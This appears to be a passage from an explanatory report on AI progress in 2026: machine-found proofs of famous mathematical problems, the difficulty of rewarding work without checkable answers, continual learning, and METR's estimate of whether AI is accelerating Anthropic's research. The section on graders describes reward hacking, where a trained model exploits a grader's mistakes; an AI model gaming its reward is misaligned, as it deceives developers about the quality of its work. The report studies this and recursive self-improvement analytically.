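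*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett) says that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The loophole is probably that the official problem also accepts a breakdown in a fluid under an outside force. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that needs no such force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it stronger than OpenAI's. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to construct an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes this as one of the approaches experts had expected to work.

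#### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of 1/2. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below *x* never differs from a known estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27 and 37.

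OpenAI had come part of the way in October, when its AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker statement says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026)

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two programs had confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean. Several independently written checkers accepted every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,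 reports that one of them checked 1,484,729 definitions and results and found no errors.

The human contribution was larger here than in OpenAI's work. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the results OpenAI released on October 6, most of which came from a single prompt. Kakaes puts the number of OpenAI results at 377, while Williams puts it at 706. Alpöge says he chose the ideas to combine and a simpler case in which to try them. Claude then suggested decisive steps and did much of the technical work, some of it in areas Alpöge had not mastered.

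Neither company has explained in detail how it trained the models behind these results. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers almost certainly helped, because it suits mathematics well, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the ability came from this training and how much from pretraining.

### Open-ended discovery or search with a checker

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if its later results keep surprising an observer and its earlier results help the observer predict them. The surprise is easy to show when the observers are mathematicians. Williams reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

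How much people can learn from the results is less clear. Alpöge, Buckmaster and a colleague wrote a readable proof for the Euler equations, and Tao thinks the general strategy of their Navier–Stokes proof is clear. The Riemann proof was almost unreadable at first. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the original proof still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. But at least one expert, Alpöge, did learn from earlier AI results. He recognized that one of OpenAI's proofs contained a simpler relative of the method he went on to use.

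Five days before OpenAI's agents were announced, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could make it less useful as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct use in weather forecasting or engineering, so much of the problem's value lies in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it. If people didn't develop those methods, the case for calling the process open-ended for human observers would be weaker, even if AI systems kept finding new theorems.

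No finite list of theorems can show that discoveries will continue forever. DeepMind's agent AdA kept gaining new skills for about a month, then leveled off. But mathematics is a far richer domain than AdA's simulated world, and mathematicians can always pose new questions.

A stronger objection is that people posed all four problems. Erdős, Riemann and others had picked out questions worth answering, and a proof or counterexample could settle each one. The systems had to find the answers, but they didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) compares Alpöge's achievement to finding a book in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that this gives Alpöge too passive a role.

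The comparison also makes the search seem easier than it was, since nobody finds a long proof by chance. Whoever finds one must recognize promising lines of argument early. That judgment is part of what makes a good mathematician, and the 2026 results show that AI systems now have a good deal of it, with or without an expert to guide them.

AlphaGo is probably the best comparison for the systems of 2026. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended within Go, and the newer systems plausibly qualify within mathematics. Mathematics is much broader than Go, and its results are useful in other sciences, but both have rules that a computer can apply to tell success from failure. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, so success in mathematics alone can't establish superintelligence across nearly all intellectual tasks.

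The Riemann proof may still be evidence of something beyond search. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Tao's first impression of the actual proof was that it draws on the full power of modern number theory, which could mean that it contains a new idea or that it recombines old ones on an enormous scale. If it contains a new idea, mathematicians or other AI systems should be able to use it to solve problems Alpöge and Claude never intended it for.

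## Tasks without checkable answers, and learning on the job

A proof checker can confirm or reject a long proof without human help, but no program can do the same for a business strategy, a novel or a choice of research topic. A superintelligence would have to be good at most work of this kind. People get better at it by doing it for years, but a language model normally stops learning when its developer releases it.

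### Why some work is hard to reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. For much professional work, good scores are slow to arrive, expensive to produce or a matter of opinion.

A company that changes its strategy may wait years for the result, and its managers never find out how the old strategy would have done. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Terence Tao* (2026) points out that confirming a correct scientific idea can take decades or even millennia, and that the better theory may predict worse in the meantime. When Copernicus put the Sun at the center in 1543, his predictions were hardly better than the old ones, so a reward for accurate predictions would have given him little credit. His theory also implied that stars appear to shift position over the year, but astronomers did not measure this shift until 1838.

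Expert grading is quicker but costs too much. To train a model on 10,000 business problems, a developer might have it write 16 plans for each. An expert who spent half an hour on each plan would need 80,000 hours, or 40 working years, to grade them all. Experts also disagree, and if a developer averages their scores, the model learns what experts tend to like, which may exclude the most original work.

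Choosing what to research is hard for all these reasons. Kahn reported that Demis Hassabis would not compare AI with human intelligence until it comes up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, a "much harder" task than settling existing ones.

### Graders, rubrics and simulations

The cheapest substitute for an expert is another model that grades the work. Its scores contain mistakes, and the model being trained tends to learn to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. Suppose one essay in a thousand contains something the grader greatly overrates, such as an invented quotation, and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring essay. The more essays the developer generates, the more likely it is that the one kept contains such a flaw.

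| Essays written | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

A flaw in a grader hardly matters when the grader picks the best of ten essays, but it almost always decides the winner when there are ten thousand. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring behavior more common and then searches for behavior that scores even higher. DeepSeek used a grader based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training R1, because longer use led to reward hacking.

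A rubric makes the grader's job easier by dividing quality into separate questions:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here *cᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the criterion's weight. For a memo on a company takeover, one criterion might be whether the memo names the authority that has to approve the deal. Moonshot AI used rubrics to train Kimi K2. The model used them to compare its own answers, and Moonshot kept improving the model's judgment with tasks that had checkable answers.

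Rubrics work well when experts can say in advance what a good answer contains, but they require a lot of expert labor. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write rubrics and sample answers and explain their reasoning. The companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year. A memo can also meet every criterion in a rubric and still give bad advice, and an unusual strategy may succeed because it breaks a rule that most experts would have included.

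Developers also build simulated workplaces. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A program can often check the final state of a spreadsheet, but longer tasks give less feedback for the same computation. An agent that works for two hours before its result can be scored could have finished 120 one-minute tasks in that time. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that "grindability", roughly how easily a model can practice a task repeatedly, is as important as whether the result can be checked.

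A simulated business can run much faster than a real one, but its customers and competitors behave only as the designers expected. A model could therefore become excellent at the simulation while still being mediocre at running a real business.

### Whether skill carries over

Developers would not need a good grader for every task if training on mathematics and code also improved a model's judgment elsewhere. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and that these models then proved useful in many other fields.

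METR's ratings of evaluations designed by AI give this some support. These designs, which no program can score, improved within a year, but METR still found none useful. Ability outside mathematics and programming seems to be rising, but from a much lower level. These results don't show how much of the rise comes from transfer, because companies also buy expert examples from many other fields.

Patel's experience with his own podcast is similar. In June 2025 he rated models five out of ten at rewriting transcripts, choosing clips and helping with essays. In November 2026 he said GPT-6 did basically everything much better than GPT-3 but still couldn't be his video editor.

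Dario Amodei's main reservation is also about tasks whose results are hard to check, according to Frontier Voices. His examples are writing a novel and planning a mission to Mars. The Mars plan is harder to learn from, because readers can judge a novel in a few days, while testing the plan would take years and cost billions of dollars.

This obstacle could prevent superintelligence. A system with only average judgment in management, strategy and writing would not outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, even if it excelled at mathematics. The obstacle is unlikely to be permanent, because people develop good judgment from slow and unreliable feedback. But AI is much less certain to do the same within ten years than to keep improving at mathematics.

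### Why a released model stops learning

Developers normally leave a model's parameters, or weights, fixed after release. A user's corrections go into the context, the text the model reads before it answers. Hernández-Lobato (2026) notes in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* that a conventional model has to reread this material for every request and loses it when the request ends.

One reason developers keep a finished model's weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. The same parameters contribute to many skills, and training on new text changes whichever parameters improve the model's predictions of that text, even if other skills depend on their old values. A model trained further on Swahili alone may get worse at French. Smaller changes do less damage but also teach the model less. *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training* (Yildirim,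 Gok Yildirim and Vanschoren) describes this as a trade-off between stability and plasticity.

The simplest remedy is replay, mixing some of the old training text with the new. Outside researchers often can't do this because developers usually don't release their pretraining data. In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Kumar (2025) tested a method that doesn't need the old data by adding Galician, Swahili and Urdu. The method freezes the model and trains small additions, called low-rank adapters, in some of its first and last layers. These layers mainly translate into and out of English, while the middle layers do most of the reasoning.

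An adapter has few adjustable numbers because it describes a change to a large grid as the product of two narrow grids. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, an adapter 16 numbers wide has 131,072 adjustable numbers, 0.8% as many. Kumar's method gave the best overall balance between learning the new languages and keeping the old ones. It reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

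Cost is another reason. Chips run a model efficiently when many conversations share the same weights. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel estimates that a sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3 should serve more than 2,400 conversations at once. A single user with private weights might use the chips over a hundred times less efficiently. A large company could afford its own version much more easily because its employees and agents would share it.

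Fixed weights also make safety testing simpler. If a model changed every day, tests run before release would soon be out of date, and malicious users might be able to teach it harmful behavior.

Some researchers expect to solve these practical problems. Richard Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

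### Long contexts, notes and retraining

Developers have three main substitutes for continual learning. They can let the model read a longer context, have it write notes for later sessions, or retrain it from time to time.

The words an employee takes in over six months are not far beyond what models can read at once. Patel estimates that people take in about 2,000 words an hour, which would come to two million words over six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours. Some models could already read a million tokens at once in 2025. But an employee also sees screens, drawings and faces, which take many more tokens to represent. Long contexts also require a lot of computation. A standard model compares each token with all earlier ones, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

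Notes take far fewer resources but leave things out. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. A student tries to play, fails, and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the instructions and tries a difficult piece for the first time. Patel thought this would fail however good the instructions were, because a player has to practice. He had seen a milder version of the problem with Anthropic's coding tool, which would undo an improvement he had made with it because its summary of the session omitted the reason for the change.

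Retraining can change the model's skills, but only after a delay. A company could collect records of its model's work in thousands of workplaces and train the next version on them. This should help with problems that many workplaces share. It is less useful for learning what one editor or client prefers, unless that editor or client has their own version of the model.

Amodei thinks companies may not need to solve continual learning first. In Frontier Voices' summary of his view, larger models with very long contexts may be enough to transform the economy. Models well short of superintelligence might do that, so the claim doesn't settle whether long contexts are enough for superintelligence. Patel doubted even the economic claim. In 2025 he expected less than 25% of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped, because models that couldn't learn a job would complete some of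 its tasks but not replace the employee. In August 2026 he still thought that models with only written notes could not do whole jobs as well as people.

The lack of continual learning seems more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it. The knowledge that makes someone an excellent chemist or lawyer is mostly the same in every workplace, and a developer can train a model on it before release. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI also gives the system three months to prepare, which leaves time for retraining. Jobs that depend on local knowledge would be slower to automate. The obstacle would be more serious if the best research also depended on years of experience that people can't put into words.

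### Methods that change the weights

Some recent methods store new knowledge in the model itself. Hernández-Lobato proposes a second, small network that turns a user's facts and corrections into temporary changes to the main model. It would keep revising these changes during the conversation, so the model wouldn't have to reread everything. The proposal includes a protocol for comparing this approach with long contexts and with looking up stored documents.

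Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights, a set of graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model looked for the cause of its mistakes and edited the weights without further training. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers, on 490 problems it had not seen. Accuracy only rose over its first eight sessions that ended in an edit. This took hours on one graphics chip.

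The researchers also gave the model a damaged copy of itself. It found the corrupted part and replaced it with values of its own, which raised the copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7% to 70%, compared with about 84% for the undamaged model. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves, so this ability may improve as models grow.

Learning across the experiment's eight sessions is still far from learning a job over years, and the model needed graded answers to identify its mistakes. The same method could make a model worse where nobody can grade the work reliably, so continual learning depends partly on solving the reward problem.

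Commenting on Patel's 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt considers both weaknesses a matter of degree and says both are improving, so on his view continual learning should arrive gradually. Patel also expects it to arrive gradually. In December 2025, he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release an early version in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

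### How much practice people and models need

Sample efficiency is how much a person or model learns from a given amount of experience. People are far more sample-efficient than models. The table shows Patel's comparisons from June 2026.

| Skill | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Driving | About 20 hours of lessons, after 16 years of other experience | At least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the 16 years |
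| Controlling a robot | Hours, by remote control | Millions of hours of demonstrations, still not enough for complex tasks |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, 165,000 times a person's 200 million. This ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learned far more languages and subjects than any person knows. Comparing a self-driving car with a teenager learning to drive is fairer because both learn the same task, though the car may have to meet a higher safety standard.

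One objection is that evolution did most of the training in advance. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or less than a gigabyte, while the leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution mainly supplied good learning rules and goals. Another objection is that people also learn from sight, sound and touch, which would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind and deaf people are in general just as intelligent, so Patel doubts this extra data explains much.

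Larger models learn more from each token, but the scaling law limits how much more. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model could match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens, instead of the 1.4 trillion Chinchilla used. That is still over 900 times what a person takes in by adulthood. Patel concludes that people learn according to a different scaling law, so closing the gap would require new methods.

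AI companies can partly make up for this with volume. Once a model learns a skill, all its copies can use it. Greenblatt expects such workarounds to advance AI considerably, and thinks that full automation of AI research will probably come before AI matches the best people at learning on the job. He also estimates that the brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. A training run of 10²⁷ operations is more than 3,000 times that, so a model that learned as much per operation as a person would quickly become vastly superhuman.

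Poor sample efficiency thus doesn't block superintelligence where models can practice easily, as in programming, but it could leave lasting gaps where experience is rare. No company can collect a million examples of financial crises, and a newly discovered disease has no history to learn from. Patel thinks even software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data. In June 2026 he said he would bet on demand for human engineers being higher in 2028 than when he spoke.

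### Why Patel changed his forecast

In a June 2025 essay, Patel put even odds on AI learning any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. He thought copies of a model could then work in every occupation and pool what they learned, so the model might in effect become a superintelligence without any better algorithms. A commenter who had helped write *AI 2027* agreed with most of the essay but put even odds on AI learning this well by the end of 2028, expecting automated AI research to speed up the necessary inventions.

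Patel (2026) has since adopted much the same argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible. Earlier in 2026 he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

Patel changed his mind because AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him that AI could automate AI research while still lacking continual learning. Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. He also thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models, even if nobody understands why it works. In 2025, Patel expected learning on the job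 to lead to superintelligence. He now expects automated researchers to come first and then to give AI the abilities it lacks.

Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that AI research already has good measures, such as pretraining loss and how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game test directly measures learning from little experience, and a company can easily repeat it. But testing whether an AI learns an editor's job in six months takes six months, unless researchers can simulate the job well. The last steps towards learning on the job might therefore take longer than Patel's comparison with mathematics suggests.

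Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, is more skeptical. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, which will make experiments much easier. But he doesn't expect this to dramatically change the nature of the models, and he thinks good ideas will become more valuable as execution gets easier.

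Patel thinks many important ideas combine existing ones, and that AI is good at finding such combinations. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who believes someone could have invented it two years earlier, since attention, its central component, already existed. The example only partly supports Patel, because the right components are easy to pick out in hindsight, but researchers at the time also had many others that led nowhere.

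## Whether AI can speed up its own development

In Patel's route to superintelligence, automated researchers come first and then invent what AI still lacks. This depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the research improves AI. Companies already use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. Two things work against the loop: ideas get harder to find, and researchers have to test them on a limited number of chips.

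### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Imagine a company where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Whenever the AI makes its own software twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research work. If the next doubling took as much work as the last, it would take half the time. In practice it takes more work, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. If *f* is the factor by which the work grows from one doubling to the next, then

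time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × f / 2

The loop accelerates if *f* is below 2, because each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If *f* is above 2, the software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

This calculation leaves out experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula for including them:

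progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress is the speed of research on algorithms. Labor is the effective work of researchers, human or AI, and compute is the computing power they have for experiments. All three start at 1. If both inputs double, research goes twice as fast. If only labor doubles, research speeds up by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because researchers have more ideas to test on the same chips. This factor replaces the 2 in the first formula, so with fixed chips the loop accelerates only if *f* is below 1.46.

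The table shows how long the fourth doubling would take if the first took 12 months.

| Growth in work per doubling (*f*) | If only labor matters | If experiments also limit research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 1.6 | 6.1 months | 16 months |
| 2.4 | 21 months | 53 months |

At *f* = 1.6, the need for experiments determines whether the loop accelerates or fades. Experts disagree about such cases. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, some expect better software alone to produce several years of progress within a single year. Others agree that AI would speed up research but think that scarce computing power or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would prevent an intelligence explosion.

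The estimates in the last column may be too pessimistic, because more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, and companies keep buying chips. But a doubling that depends on a training run of several months can't happen in a few weeks, however fast the researchers think.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

With compute fixed, doubling the speed of algorithmic research takes about 3.5 times as much labor (2^(1/0.55)). If compute grows in step with labor, doubling both is enough.

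Greenblatt defines the increase in labor strictly. AI provides a fourfold increase if the company would be equally happy to lose it and have all its staff do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would help much less. AI could write 90% of the code without making anyone ten times as productive.

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to growth in training compute. For overall progress to go twice as fast, algorithmic research must then go 2.5 times as fast, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. The labor this requires depends heavily on the exponent, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible.

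| Exponent for labor | Labor needed to double algorithmic research | Labor needed to double overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 21 times |

In spring 2026, estimates of how much labor AI was adding differed widely. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output in a company survey. Anthropic said that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt thought a fivefold gain would be enough, but he doubted the survey. He guessed that the actual gain was only 1.55-fold, which would speed up overall progress by 18%.

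Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the gain from AI using data on code output instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, the gain per researcher under a standard economic model is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Algorithmic research would then be 1.77 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula.

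The result hardly changes whether code and other work are poor or good substitutes for each other. In the extreme case, where each line of code needs a fixed amount of other work, code output could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so thinking and planning did not strictly limit how much code researchers could use.

Kwa's estimate is weakest in assuming that the new code is as valuable as the old. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for these extra lines lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand.

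More recent figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). At 45-fold, the result of Kwa's model depends heavily on how well code and other work substitute for each other. The gain per researcher is 3.7 if they are poor substitutes and 12 if they are good ones. The jump from eightfold also suggests that the amount of code is becoming a worse guide to its value.

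A randomized experiment avoids this problem by measuring results. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

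If AI research as a whole gained that much, Greenblatt's formula implies that four months of model improvements sped up algorithmic research by 38%. But this was a pilot with a single task, and success could be measured by timing. The comparison also doesn't show how much either model helps over using no AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of whether AI is already speeding up its own development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

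METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
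| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look too large. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that the scores overstate the models' abilities.

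METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study. If the pace of progress had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic did see "signs of life".

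The study found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This finding matters most for the loop, but outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

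Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

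Bot Mutiny describes two other problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic had also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. However, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. That makes it less likely that they interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit their own views.

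If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculated that doubling the pace would take four to nine times the labor. She then raised this to perhaps ten times, because several months of faster progress had already used up some of the easier ideas. AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

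Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make overall progress about three times as fast, which is at the upper end of METR's range. The staff may be overestimating the gain. Programmers in METR's earlier trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do.

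Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In April 2026, Anthropic considered itself well short of a doubling. In its securities filing that fall, it said it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it has already done so.

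METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but experiments need computing power too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, an extra chip is worth more when there are more ideas to test. If the price per chip stays the same, a company with four times the labor does best by using four times the computing power.

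Research would then go four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor would account for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, so Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

This assumes that Anthropic could get the chips without paying more for each, but it would have to outbid other buyers or take chips from training and from paying customers. If it only doubled research compute while labor grew fourfold, labor would contribute 71% of the gain, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 57%. Nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth, because Anthropic has not published how much computing power its experiments use.

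Tadepalli and METR may also be assigning credit differently. If Anthropic added chips only because AI gave it more ideas worth testing, the gain from those chips would also disappear without AI, so one could credit AI with the whole gain. But the chips' share still matters for the future, because if they produced nearly half of the gain, the loop can't keep accelerating at the same rate unless the supply of chips keeps up. Tadepalli points out that limiting research compute would then be an effective way to slow the loop.

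*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread, gives a quite different explanation. Epoch's index for the best models across all companies began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. This acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not accelerate similarly until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled and then stayed about constant.

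OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace of improvement once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to AI agents, which were not good enough then to help much. If AI had since caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

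This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR's view that factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration. It also weakens one argument for AI's role, that the faster pace has lasted, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. But reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster at Anthropic in 2026, and reinforcement learning hardly affects that loss.

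A single large improvement could also make the trend look steeper than it is. The scores of Anthropic's public models, taken alone, could reflect a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but METR's data on unreleased models count against this. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterward, and found a good fit when the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. That would still be a large acceleration, but closer to METR's lower estimates than to a doubling.

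AI therefore seems likely to be speeding up research at Anthropic, but less likely to have doubled the pace by itself. Data from the next year should make this clearer. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic's index rising in a straight line, while a self-reinforcing loop should make the line steeper with each generation of models. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project has since built METR's findings into its own forecast.

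### What AI researchers still can't do alone

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon was above the trend, but DeepMind credited that to more computing power and investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

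Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads DeepMind now that Hassabis has handed over its daily management, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). He may have meant gains made after the October data ended. Both statements can also be true of the same period. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research work to keep a steady pace, and AI may have supplied it. An executive also has commercial reasons to describe a product this way, so the October figures are better evidence than the interview.

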